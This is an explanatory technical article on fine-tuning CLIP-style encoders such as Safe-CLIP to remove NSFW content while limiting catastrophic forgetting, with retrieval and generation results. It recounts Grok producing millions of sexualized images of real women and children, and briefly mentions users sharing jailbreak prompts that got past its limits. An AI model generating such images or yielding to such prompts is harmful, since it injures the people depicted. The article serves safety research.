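# Removing NSFW content from vision-language models while preserving their pre-trained knowledge

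## How vision-language models acquire unsafe content and what removing it can cost

A vision-language model is a neural network, or several joined together, that processes both images and text. Some match images with captions, some generate images from written requests, and others answer questions about images. Developers train them on images that automated programs collect from the web, paired with the text that appeared beside each image. The largest collections hold billions of these pairs, far too many for people to check, and some of the content is pornographic, violent or hateful. A model trained on them can later find, describe or produce similar material, usually called NSFW ("not safe for work") content.

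Researchers can remove some of this ability from a finished model. But the same network also holds knowledge about dogs, kitchens and road signs, and training that suppresses unsafe content tends to damage that knowledge too. Evaluating any method therefore requires measuring both how much unsafe behaviour it removes and how much ordinary ability the model loses.

### One encoder, three kinds of model

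The simplest vision-language model discussed here is the CLIP-style encoder, named after CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It consists of two networks, one that converts an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that converts text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until an image and its caption produce similar vectors. The encoder measures how well an image and a text match but cannot generate either. This measurement is enough to run an image search, sort photographs into classes or select captioned images for a new dataset.

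An image generator such as Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors. Guided by those vectors, a denoising network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and a third network converts the result into a picture. Developers usually use a pre-trained text encoder, keep its weights fixed, and train only the denoising network.

Models such as LLaVA give text answers to questions about an image. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, and a language model processes these together with the user's question and writes a reply.

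In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) worked with the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP because the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses its text encoder and the vision-language model LLaVA uses its image encoder. They could alter one CLIP model, plug its encoders into the two larger systems, and change what both produce without retraining either.

Replacing the text encoder in Stable Diffusion only works, however, if the altered encoder $T$ stays close to the original $T_0$ on harmless text, so that $T(t) \approx T_0(t)$ for any harmless text $t$. The denoising network learned to respond to the original encoder's vectors. If the vectors for ordinary prompts shift, the network receives inputs unlike those in its training and may draw the wrong thing. Preserving the old knowledge is therefore a practical requirement for every component that uses the encoder's output, regardless of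 how well the encoder performs by itself.

### Embeddings, the contrastive loss and a small classification

The vector that an encoder assigns to an image or a text is its embedding. In ViT-L/14 an embedding has 768 numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction stand for inputs that the encoder treats as similar in meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

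$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training works on batches of pairs. Take $N$ images $v_1,\dots,v_N$ with captions $t_1,\dots,t_N$, and write $V$ for the image encoder and $T$ for the text encoder. The contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, is

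$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(V(v_i),T(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(V(v_i),T(t_j))/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(V(v_i),T(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(V(v_j),T(t_i))/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch. It approaches 1 when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others, so its logarithm approaches 0. The second fraction compares caption $i$ with every image in the same way. Lowering the loss therefore increases the similarity between each image and its caption and decreases the similarity of all mismatched pairs. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

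The formula applies in the same way to every image-caption pair, whatever the image shows. The encoder therefore learns positions in the embedding space for a pornographic photograph and its caption, just as it does for a picture of a lighthouse and its caption. This is how unsafe content enters the space, even when the training procedure works correctly.

The encoder can use the same similarities to classify images without any training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Suppose a user has a photograph of a dog and three class names, each written as a short caption such as "a photo of a dog". The encoder embeds the photograph and the captions, and the predicted class is the one whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. The similarities below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them using the first fraction in the loss, with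 $\tau = 0.01$.

| Class name | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after a small shift | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 95.3% | 0.23 | 26.9% |
| cat | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.24 | 73.1% |
| bicycle | 0.15 | under 0.1% | 0.15 | under 0.1% |

In the first case, the encoder labels the photograph "dog" with apparent confidence, although the raw margin over "cat" is only 0.03. The right-hand columns show that if further training moves the photograph and the dog caption apart by 0.04 and changes nothing else, the answer becomes "cat". Closely related classes are often this close together, so a modest disturbance of the embedding space can reduce accuracy considerably even when no single embedding has moved far.

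### What "NSFW" covers

In everyday use, "NSFW" mostly means pornography, but research on encoders uses the term much more broadly. Poppi and colleagues adopted a list of twenty categories from earlier work by Patrick Schramowski and others. Only two, nudity and sexual content, fit the everyday meaning. Nine concern injury and suffering: violence, brutality, cruelty, abuse, harm, suffering, suicide, blood, and bodily fluids. Another five cover weapons, theft, vandalism, drug use, and other illegal activity, and the last four are hate, humiliation, harassment, and obscene gestures. A method can do well on the whole list and poorly on sexual images, or the reverse, so an average over all the categories should be interpreted with care.

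The list's categories are also awkward to apply. Read literally, they include a photograph of a wound in a nursing textbook, the nudes in a gallery's catalogue of Renaissance painting, and the images of weapons and violence that a school lesson on the First World War can hardly avoid. Whether such an image is unsafe depends on who is looking at it and why, neither of which the image shows.

Unsafe content is hard to define, even when the category is narrow. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) chose to filter the concept "child" out of training data, partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is so hard to define that effective filters for it are hard to build. Automatic classifiers also disagree about which images are unsafe. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four classifiers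 on the same set of generated images, and the share marked unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. They note that "unsafe" here means unsafe under the classifier's policy, which is different from what the law prohibits.

The harm has nonetheless been most visible in sexual images. In December 2025 the company then called xAI gave all users of its chatbot, Grok, tools for generating and editing images. People on the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualized images of women, by a conservative count in The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies under consumer protection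 law. Virginia alleges that the developer left out safeguards that most of its large competitors build in, Rankin (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The company says it promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

The scale of the Grok case is unusually well measured. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that the use of AI for non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

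The Virginia complaint is mostly about safeguards outside the model, such as its standing instructions and the limits on who may use it. The state says that users shared "jailbreak" prompts that got past the limits, and that a standalone app and website still produced the images after X had announced restrictions. Changing the model itself is meant to reduce the unsafe content that such prompts can produce.

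### How researchers measure removal and loss

Researchers most often evaluate encoders by retrieval. They use a caption as a query, rank a pool of images by cosine similarity to it, and check where the correct image ranks. R@1 is the share of queries for which the correct image ranks first, and R@10 is the share for which it ranks in the top ten. The test also works in reverse, with images as queries and captions in the pool. When both the queries and the pool are safe, R@1 measures how much of its original ability the encoder has kept.

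Unsafe-to-safe retrieval uses the same procedure to test safety. It needs quadruplets, each containing a safe image and caption and an unsafe image and caption meant to match them. The query is the unsafe caption. Poppi and colleagues search a pool of both safe and unsafe images and count an answer as correct only if the safe image from the query's quadruplet ranks first. Higher scores are better. An unaltered CLIP scores 2.0% on their version, as expected, because it normally ranks some image that fits the unsafe caption above that safe image. A miss is ambiguous because the top-ranked image may be unsafe or just a different harmless picture.

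A related test without pairs measures how often the top result for an unsafe query is also unsafe, so a lower rate is better. The rate depends heavily on the pool, because when few safe items are close to the query, the encoder has few alternatives to unsafe results.

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images for which the encoder picks the right class name. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) averages it over eleven datasets. These include ImageNet (1,000 object classes), several ImageNet variants made of sketches or difficult photographs, and specialised collections of flowers, pets, cars and textures. Of all the measures, this one comes closest to testing general knowledge, because most of the datasets have little in common with safety-training data.

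The standard safety test for image generators is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by users of these generators and sorted into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Poppi and colleagues generate five images for each prompt and report the share that automatic classifiers flag. NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 detects a broad range of inappropriate content. Different papers use these classifiers differently, which is one reason the same model can receive different scores. Many I2P prompts look innocuous. When Poppi and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to classify them, it labelled only 13.9% as NSFW, yet Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced flagged images 35.7% of the time.

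Researchers use FID and CLIP score to check whether a generator still works. To compute FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, they pass real and generated images through an image-recognition network, summarise each set by the mean and spread of its features, and measure the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID means the generated images, as a group, resemble the real ones more closely. CLIP score is the cosine similarity between a prompt and the image generated from it, so a higher score means the image fits the prompt better. Researchers typically compute both on captions of everyday scenes, so a generator could lose the ability to draw a surgical diagram without either score changing.

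### Filtering the data before training

If the unsafe material comes from the training data, the natural remedy is to remove it before training. There was a lot to remove from LAION-5B, an open collection of more than five billion image-text pairs from the web. LAION, a non-profit group, published it after a smaller collection, LAION-400M, which was released in 2021. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) report that people using LAION-400M's search tool kept finding pornographic and violent images, even when their queries seemed harmless. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) later audited LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B for hateful content in *Into the LAIONs Den*.

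*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarizes these audits, which found significant rates of hateful content, explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs. Most seriously, the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, partly by comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. The dataset went offline in December 2023.

LAION's builders used CLIP itself as a filter, keeping pairs whose image and text matched well, but well-matched pairs can still contain unacceptable content. Birhane and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical cases in which a misogynist description of a picture passes the CLIP filter and a reasonable one fails.

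More recent datasets go through stricter checks. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of images and captions drawn mainly from the web, first dropped the 1.29 million LAION images that LAION's own later safety revision had flagged. It then excluded any image flagged by at least one of three further NSFW detectors. This removed another 1.19 million images, some of them presumably harmless, and left 118.6 million. Finally, the team manually checked the nearest neighbours of a few known NSFW images and found nothing more. These counts are only indirect evidence of how a model will behave after training on the remaining images.

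The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used the NSFW scores that came with LAION-5B to exclude high-scoring images from the training data. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers later showed the model could still generate sexually explicit images.

For encoders, the best-known evidence comes from a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a later web collection of roughly a billion pairs from which its makers had removed NSFW material. Yousaf and colleagues gave the model unsafe queries and measured how often it returned unsafe items from a pool that also held 10,000 safe ones. It did so 82.1% to 93.5% of the time, depending on the source of the images and the direction of the search. The original CLIP, trained without this filtering, did so 91.6% to 99.6% of the time. Poppi and colleagues had earlier measured much lower rates for the filtered model, 46% to 64%, but they also found it hardly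 safer than the original, and less safe on a set of images about harm and discrimination.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears. The two CLIP models differ in all their training data, not just the NSFW part, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect. Filtering was also unlikely to prevent a model from retrieving unsafe images. An encoder that has learned "knife", "blood" and "kitchen floor" from harmless pictures can match a caption about a stabbing to an image of one without having seen any such image in training. If the pool contains that image, an accurate encoder should rank it first. On this reading, the filtered model returned unsafe items because it matched text and images accurately, which is consistent with its higher text-to-image R@1 on safe retrieval (46.7%, against 36.8% for the original CLIP).

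Friedrich and colleagues got a cleaner answer from a controlled experiment on image generators. They trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of a dataset of about eight million images, 1.2% of which a classifier had marked as unsafe. They removed these images for one version and duplicated them for others, keeping the architecture, number of training steps and random seed fixed. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe output. They used two more models to test a stricter filter and a different source of images.

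| Training data | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe (the original mix) | 20.6% |
| None flagged by one classifier | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| None flagged by one classifier, real web images | 23.1% |

Filtering clearly reduces unsafe output, but the unsafe share levels off well above zero. The strictest filter discarded another 14.7% of a pool that one classifier had already labeled safe, yet more than one in eight generated images was still unsafe. Missed images are unlikely to explain this, since a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the default filtered pool. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator combines individually safe parts into unsafe pictures, using the same ability that lets it draw an astronaut on a horse. The text encoder also contributes.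 With filtered data, the unsafe share was 14.7% using the ordinary CLIP text encoder and 9.6% using the Safe-CLIP version.

The effect varied widely by category. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that the original mix added over the filtered one. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Across all conditions, sexual content and nudity tracked the training data most closely, whereas hate and self-harm showed no significant relation to it. A plausible reason is that a network must be trained on images of naked bodies to draw them well, while humiliation depends largely on context. Filtering is therefore more useful for sexual content than the overall averages suggest.

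On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images the models produced were unsafe, whatever their training data, so filtering helps only when a prompt seeks or invites unsafe output. Filtering hardly changed the measured image quality, with FID going from 27.9 to 28.1 and CLIP score from 0.260 to 0.261. This is only limited evidence in favour of filtering, because the filter removed barely one image in eighty and the test captions described everyday scenes. Medical or artistic images could have got worse without affecting these scores.

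Creţu and colleagues did find such a loss. They studied the effect of removing all pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content, which child-safety organisations recommend so that a model cannot combine the two. The best of more than twenty detection methods found 94% of the children. In a dataset of billions, the remaining 6% comes to millions of images. The researchers judged the protection limited for models that a company keeps on its own servers and absent for models that anyone can download and modify. The filtered models also did worse at related concepts. They had difficulty drawing playgrounds, and drawing young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". An earlier team removed all people from the training data, and their model drew no people at all, even in harmless pictures.

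The effects of filtering also do not last. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model a little further on a small set of attractive, safe photographs, the share of its outputs that were unsafe rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Commercial developers give almost every model some further training of this kind.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and catastrophic forgetting

Filtering also cannot help an existing model unless its owner retrains it from scratch. Yousaf and colleagues regard that as infeasible at the scale of LAION-5B, and Poppi and colleagues add that cleaning a dataset that large does not work well enough to be worth attempting. Results from Friedrich and colleagues suggest that Poppi and colleagues' objection is too strong for new models. For CLIP and the many systems built on it, however, the realistic option is fine-tuning, or continuing to train a finished model on a smaller dataset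 chosen for a purpose.

Much of this fine-tuning uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of the knowledge in a network sits in large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two narrow matrices, and only these two change during training:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains 1,048,576 numbers. With a rank of 16, the setting in both *Safe-CLIP* and *SafeR-CLIP*, $B$ has 1,024 rows and 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows and 1,024 columns. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many as $W_0$, which saves memory and computing time. Deleting the added matrices restores the original model exactly.

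Changing so few numbers does not guarantee a small effect on the model's behavior. For an input $x$, the layer now computes $W_0x + BAx$, and the second term is added for both pornographic photographs and photographs of dogs. Whether it is small for the dog photographs depends on the training data and the loss function.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains further on a narrower task or dataset. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks. Each training step adjusts them to reduce the error on the new examples, and no term in the loss measures whether performance gets worse on inputs missing from the new dataset. The model may even improve on data that resembles the new examples, so testing only on such data can miss the problem. Yousaf and colleagues found that Safe-CLIP raised text-to-image R@1 from 36.8% to 49.1% on safe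 test pairs of the kind it had trained on, while average zero-shot accuracy on the eleven other datasets fell from 74.3% to 52.2%.

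## Safe-CLIP: moving unsafe inputs to safe positions

Safe-CLIP, which Poppi and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, was the first attempt to fine-tune unsafe content out of a CLIP-style encoder. Later methods get better results, but they are mostly revisions of Safe-CLIP and are hard to understand without it. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), a paper from largely the same group, compared Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP as text encoders for Stable Diffusion v1.4. On I2P prompts, classifiers flagged 21.8% of the images made with Safe-CLIP and 3.5% of those made with ShieldCLIP.

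In an early version, *Removing NSFW Concepts from Vision-and-Language Models*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) trained only the text encoder, reasoning that text is the main input to both image search and image generation. The conference version trains both encoders, so it also covers unsafe images that a user searches with or shows to a model such as LLaVA.

### The goal

Safe-CLIP does not make the encoder reject unsafe inputs. The encoder still returns an embedding for every input, but for an unsafe one it should return the embedding that a harmless version would have received. Let $t^\star$ be an unsafe caption and let $c$ be an imaginary cleaning function that deletes everything unsafe from a caption and leaves the rest. With $T$ for the encoder in training and $T_0$ for the frozen reference model, the goal is

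$$T(t^\star)\approx T(c(t^\star))\approx T_0(c(t^\star))$$

where $\approx$ means high cosine similarity. If the first half holds, the unsafe part of a caption makes no difference to the new encoder. The second half requires the new encoder to put the cleaned caption where the old one put it, so that Stable Diffusion can still use the result. The same condition applies to images, with $V$ and $V_0$ in place of $T$ and $T_0$.

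An encoder that met this condition perfectly could not distinguish an unsafe caption from its cleaned version, so it would be useless for detecting unsafe content. HySAC, a later method, is designed to avoid this drawback.

The cleaning function $c$ does not exist, so Poppi and colleagues could not compute $c(t^\star)$ directly. Instead, they took a harmless caption $t$, had a language model write an unsafe variant $t^\star$, and treated $t$ as the cleaned version of $t^\star$.

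### The ViSU dataset

The result is ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), a dataset of about 165,000 quadruplets. The safe half of each quadruplet is a real photograph $v$ and its caption $t$ from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The unsafe half is synthetic. The team picked one of the twenty NSFW categories at random for each quadruplet, which keeps the categories roughly balanced, and asked the language model to work it into $t$. An image generator then made the unsafe image $v^\star$ from the resulting caption $t^\star$. Another 5,000 quadruplets are used for validation and 5,000 for testing.

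Using synthetic images avoids collecting real pictures of abuse or of people who never agreed to appear, but the accuracy of the labels then depends on how reliably the generators produce unsafe content. Twenty people checked 1,000 quadruplets for Poppi and colleagues and judged 89.6% of the "unsafe" captions and 73.2% of the "unsafe" images to be unsafe. Training therefore moves the embeddings of all the "unsafe" images, even though people found roughly a quarter of them acceptable. ShieldCLIP was designed to correct this.

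The checkers also found that 82.8% of the unsafe captions kept the meaning of their safe counterparts. But some pairs have almost nothing in common, and this mismatch motivated SafeR-CLIP.

Verified researchers can request the dataset's captions if they commit to using them only for research. The team keeps the unsafe images and the language model that wrote the captions private. However, it publishes the random seeds and instructions for recreating the images, so someone who has the captions can do so without much difficulty.

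### Four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. Two redirect unsafe inputs and two preserve safe ones. Two of the four are contrastive. For two lists of embeddings $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and $b_1,\dots,b_N$, let $C(a,b)$ be the InfoNCE loss used to train CLIP, with $a_i$ and $b_i$ in place of the image and caption embeddings and without the factor of one half. It falls when each $a_i$ moves closer to its partner $b_i$ than to the rest of the batch. In the notation of Poppi and colleagues, the four losses are then:

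$$L_{\text{redir},1}=C\big(T(t^\star),V_0(v)\big)+C\big(V(v^\star),T_0(t)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{redir},2}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(T(t_i^\star),T_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(V(v_i^\star),V_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{pres},1}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(T(t_i),T_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(V(v_i),V_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{pres},2}=C\big(T(t),V_0(v)\big)+C\big(V(v),T_0(t)\big)$$

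Every loss term compares an encoder being trained with a frozen one. Because the targets are fixed, the two trained encoders cannot minimize the losses by moving together to a new part of the embedding space.

The contrastive redirection loss, $L_{\text{redir},1}$, matches each unsafe caption with the safe image from its quadruplet, and each unsafe image with the safe caption. On its own, it would not determine the exact position of an unsafe embedding, because it depends only on the differences between similarities. If every similarity in the batch rose by 0.1, the loss would not change.

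The cosine redirection loss, $L_{\text{redir},2}$, specifies that position by comparing text with text and image with image. For captions, it reaches its minimum when the unsafe caption's embedding matches the frozen encoder's embedding of the safe one. It does not depend on any other item in the batch. Neither redirection loss includes the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of a safe input, so training on either or both could damage the embeddings of ordinary captions and photographs without increasing the loss.

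The cosine preservation loss, $L_{\text{pres},1}$, penalizes shifts in the safe embeddings. Training starts with $T = T_0$ and $V = V_0$, so every cosine in this loss starts at 1 and the loss starts at its minimum. It would not change the weights on its own, and it affects training only once the redirection losses alter the shared weights and shift the safe embeddings.

The name of the contrastive preservation loss, $L_{\text{pres},2}$, is slightly misleading, because the loss preserves the match between images and captions by improving it on COCO. It continues CLIP's original training on the safe COCO pairs, with one encoder frozen at a time. The original CLIP often fails to pick the right COCO photograph for a caption, so this loss starts well above its minimum and would change the model even without unsafe examples.

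Some evidence suggests that the cosine losses, which keep each encoder near its own targets, cannot keep text and images matched without the contrastive losses. Poppi and colleagues tested this on ShieldCLIP, which has a more elaborate objective and a newer dataset, by keeping only the cosine terms. The resulting model never retrieved unsafe images for unsafe captions, but it always retrieved unsafe captions for unsafe images. Ordinary image generation also became much worse, with an FID of 80.3 instead of 17.8.

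### One quadruplet through the four losses

An illustration in the paper pairs the safe caption "An airplane flying in a clear blue sky" with a matching photograph, and the unsafe caption "An airplane crashing into a building while people are on the street" with a generated image of the crash.

The contrastive redirection loss trains the model to match the crash caption to the blue-sky photograph rather than to the other safe photographs in the batch. Real batches hold 128 quadruplets, but the table uses three photographs and invented similarities, with $\tau=0.01$.

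| Safe photograph | Similarity to the crash caption | Probability | Similarity after training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane in a blue sky (target) | 0.21 | 11.9% | 0.26 | 98.2% |
| Street with tall buildings | 0.23 | 88.1% | 0.22 | 1.8% |
| Pizza on a table | 0.08 | under 0.1% | 0.08 | under 0.1% |

Before training, the caption is closest to the street image. This is reasonable because the caption mentions a building and people on a street. But the loss treats the street image as a wrong answer and pushes the caption away from it. The generated crash image goes through the same process with the safe captions.

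The cosine redirection loss then pulls the crash caption's embedding towards the frozen embedding of "An airplane flying in a clear blue sky", and the crash image's embedding towards the frozen embedding of the blue-sky photograph. If the similarity between the two captions starts at 0.70, the loss keeps raising it until it reaches 1.

These changes affect weights that the encoder also uses for the safe caption, so the similarity between the caption's new and old embeddings might fall from 1 to 0.95. The cosine preservation loss pushes it back toward 1. The contrastive preservation loss helps keep the blue-sky photograph as the safe caption's closest match in the batch, and the caption as the photograph's.

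If training succeeds completely, the encoder maps both captions to the same point. The unsafe caption's embedding then loses the crash, but it also loses the building, the street and the people, which are harmless and which a real cleaning function would have kept. The safe caption in a quadruplet is only a stand-in for the cleaned version, and the more it differs from that version, the more harmless meaning the encoder learns to discard.

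Poppi and colleagues train both encoders with LoRA and merge the added matrices into the weights before release, so someone who receives only the finished model cannot undo the training by deleting the matrices. They see this as an advantage over filters that a user can switch off by editing the code. The advantage is real for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but small for a generator that people run at home, because anyone can put back the freely available original CLIP encoder.

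### What Safe-CLIP removed

On the ViSU test set, Safe-CLIP found the right safe item for an unsafe query about four times as often as the original CLIP. The table gives R@1 in per cent and includes two ablations, versions of the method with parts removed.

| Model | Safe caption to photograph | Safe photograph to caption | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
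| Original CLIP | 36.8 | 39.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| No redirection (safe-only fine-tuning) | 49.9 | 48.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| No cosine terms | 41.9 | 41.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 45.9 | 45.3 | 8.0 | 19.1 |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the model still fails to rank the intended photograph first for 92% of unsafe captions. It ranks the photograph in the top ten for 46.9% of them, up from 24.8%.

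In the safe-only control, which has no redirection, R@1 for unsafe captions was 1.6%, slightly worse than for the original CLIP. The gain on these captions therefore comes entirely from redirection. The cosine terms made no real difference for unsafe captions (8.2% against 8.0%, or ten queries in 5,000), but they helped with unsafe images and on both safe tests. The ablation removes the redirection and preservation cosines together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

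For a more realistic test, Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 real unsafe images with 10,000 images from LAION-400M and searched the mix with unsafe captions. They also used real unsafe images to search a pool of harmless and unsafe captions. The unsafe images from the NudeNet classifier's training data and a public list of NSFW web addresses contain nudity and pornography, while those from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID) cover subjects such as harm and discrimination. The figures are the percentage of searches whose top result was unsafe.

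| Source of unsafe images | Caption to image, CLIP | Caption to image, Safe-CLIP | Image to caption, CLIP | Image to caption, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 57.1 | 8.4 | 65.6 | 28.8 |
| NSFW web addresses | 55.2 | 9.8 | 57.4 | 24.7 |
| SMID | 47.8 | 16.7 | 41.4 | 34.5 |

The reductions were more than 45 points for images and more than 30 for text on the two pornographic sources. The paper claims this for all three settings, but on SMID the reductions were 31.1 and 6.9 points, and images of harm or discrimination still led to unsafe captions about a third of the time. Discrimination is harder to see in a picture than nudity because recognizing it usually depends on what the viewer knows about the situation, and a training set of generated images may not teach it well.

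With Safe-CLIP as the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the share of flagged images fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, and from 24.8% to 15.9% on I2P's sexual prompts. On prompts from the ViSU test set, it fell from 26.2% to 3.6%. The drop is much larger on ViSU because its test prompts come from the same language model as its training captions and have the same plain style, while I2P prompts are full of words like "realistic" and "portrait". This gap suggests that much of what the encoder learned was specific to ViSU's kind of caption.

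Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which changes no weights, did better than Safe-CLIP on the same prompts. It steers the generator away from a fixed list of unsafe concepts during image generation. Its strongest setting lowered the I2P figure to 13.5%, and adding Safe-CLIP lowered it only to 13.0%. However, SLD degraded ordinary images more. On COCO captions, FID was 14.7 for the original generator, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP and 19.2 with the strongest SLD setting.

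The two methods can also interfere with each other. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, which uses a larger text encoder, Safe-CLIP alone cut flagged I2P images from 36.9% to 17.2%, and strong SLD alone cut them to 12.4%. Combining them gave 16.6%, which is worse than strong SLD alone. Poppi and colleagues suggest that strong guidance does not combine well with the altered embedding space. One possible reason is that SLD encodes a list of unsafe concepts to steer away from. If Safe-CLIP has moved those concepts to safe positions, SLD may be steering away from safe content instead.

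Finally, the team put the Safe-CLIP image encoder into LLaVA and asked for descriptions of the real unsafe images. The share of descriptions that GPT-3.5 classified as NSFW fell from 62.6% to 26.7% for NudeNet images, from 46.8% to 19.4% for the images from web addresses, and from 22.2% to 11.7% for SMID.

These numbers measure whether a description is clean, but a clean description can be false. In one of the paper's examples, the original LLaVA describes a sink filled with red liquid, possibly blood. With Safe-CLIP, it describes a sink filled with water and a floating spoon. Redirection is meant to make this kind of change, which may be acceptable in an app that captions holiday photographs but is a serious error for a content moderator, or for a blind person who wants to know what is in the sink.

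### Why safe retrieval improved

The retrieval table contains an apparent bonus. Safe-CLIP is better than the original CLIP at matching safe captions and photographs, with text-to-image R@1 up from 36.8% to 45.9%. Poppi and colleagues take the safe-only results as evidence that the method preserves good performance on ordinary content. (The higher figure of 49.1% from Yousaf and colleagues belongs to a replication with other training settings.)

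The improvement comes mainly from training on COCO captions and has little to do with safety. These captions are short, literal sentences about everyday scenes, unlike much of the web text that CLIP was originally trained on. The contrastive preservation loss trains the model on a very large number of them, and the safe test pairs come from the same collection.

The safe-only control supports this explanation, since it reaches 49.9% without redirection, higher than Safe-CLIP. Relative to this control, redirection lowered safe text-to-image retrieval by 4.0 points and image-to-text retrieval by 2.8 points. Comparing Safe-CLIP only with the original CLIP doesn't reveal this loss, because the gain from training on COCO is larger.

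OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger encoder, provides a second check. It scored 49.9% on the safe text-to-image test before any fine-tuning. Safe-only training left it essentially unchanged at 50.0%, while Safe-CLIP training lowered it to 48.3%. Since further training on COCO did not improve this encoder, the drop reflects only the effect of redirecting unsafe inputs.

Retrieval on COCO therefore could not have revealed a loss of knowledge about other kinds of image. The preservation losses are sums over the safe items in ViSU, so they directly constrain the encoder only on those items. Suppose training moves a photograph of a foxglove closer to the caption "snapdragon" than to "foxglove". If neither flower appears in ViSU, all four losses stay the same, and so does every retrieval score on the COCO test set. The encoder could confuse hundreds of flowers, car models and dog breeds and still appear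 to have improved.

The paper's supplementary results show signs of such a loss. When Poppi and colleagues generated images from LAION-400M captions, which are more varied than COCO's, the damage was somewhat greater. FID rose by 1.8 points instead of 1.0, and CLIP score fell by 0.011 instead of 0.007. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 also scored lower on all four general benchmarks they tested.

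| Benchmark | What it tests | Original LLaVA 1.5 | With Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | Recognising what is in an image | 1513.4 | 1267.5 |
| MME, cognition | Reasoning about an image | 355.7 | 302.5 |
| MMMU | Exam questions from many subjects | 35.1% | 33.1% |
| AI2D | Questions about diagrams | 54.8% | 50.4% |
| POPE | Whether an object is really in the image | 87.0% | 82.8% |

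Safe-CLIP lowers LLaVA's MME perception score by 16%, which is substantial for a change meant to leave ordinary images alone, although the paper says it "only partially degrades" LLaVA's performance. Forgetting may not be the only cause. Safe-CLIP's losses constrain a single embedding for each image, but LLaVA takes in a vector for each small patch of the image, and those vectors can change even when the overall embedding doesn't. Zero-shot classification, on which Yousaf and colleagues measured a 22-point fall, avoids this complication because it uses the single embedding directly.

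## Why safety training made CLIP forget

Yousaf and colleagues ran a control that helps explain the fall in zero-shot accuracy. They retrained Safe-CLIP and ran safe-only fine-tuning with the same settings for both, using a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 48 and nine passes through the data. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, averaged over eleven datasets and for one of them, Flowers102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

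| Model | Average of eleven datasets | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| Safe-only fine-tuning | 67.3 | 60.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 43.6 |

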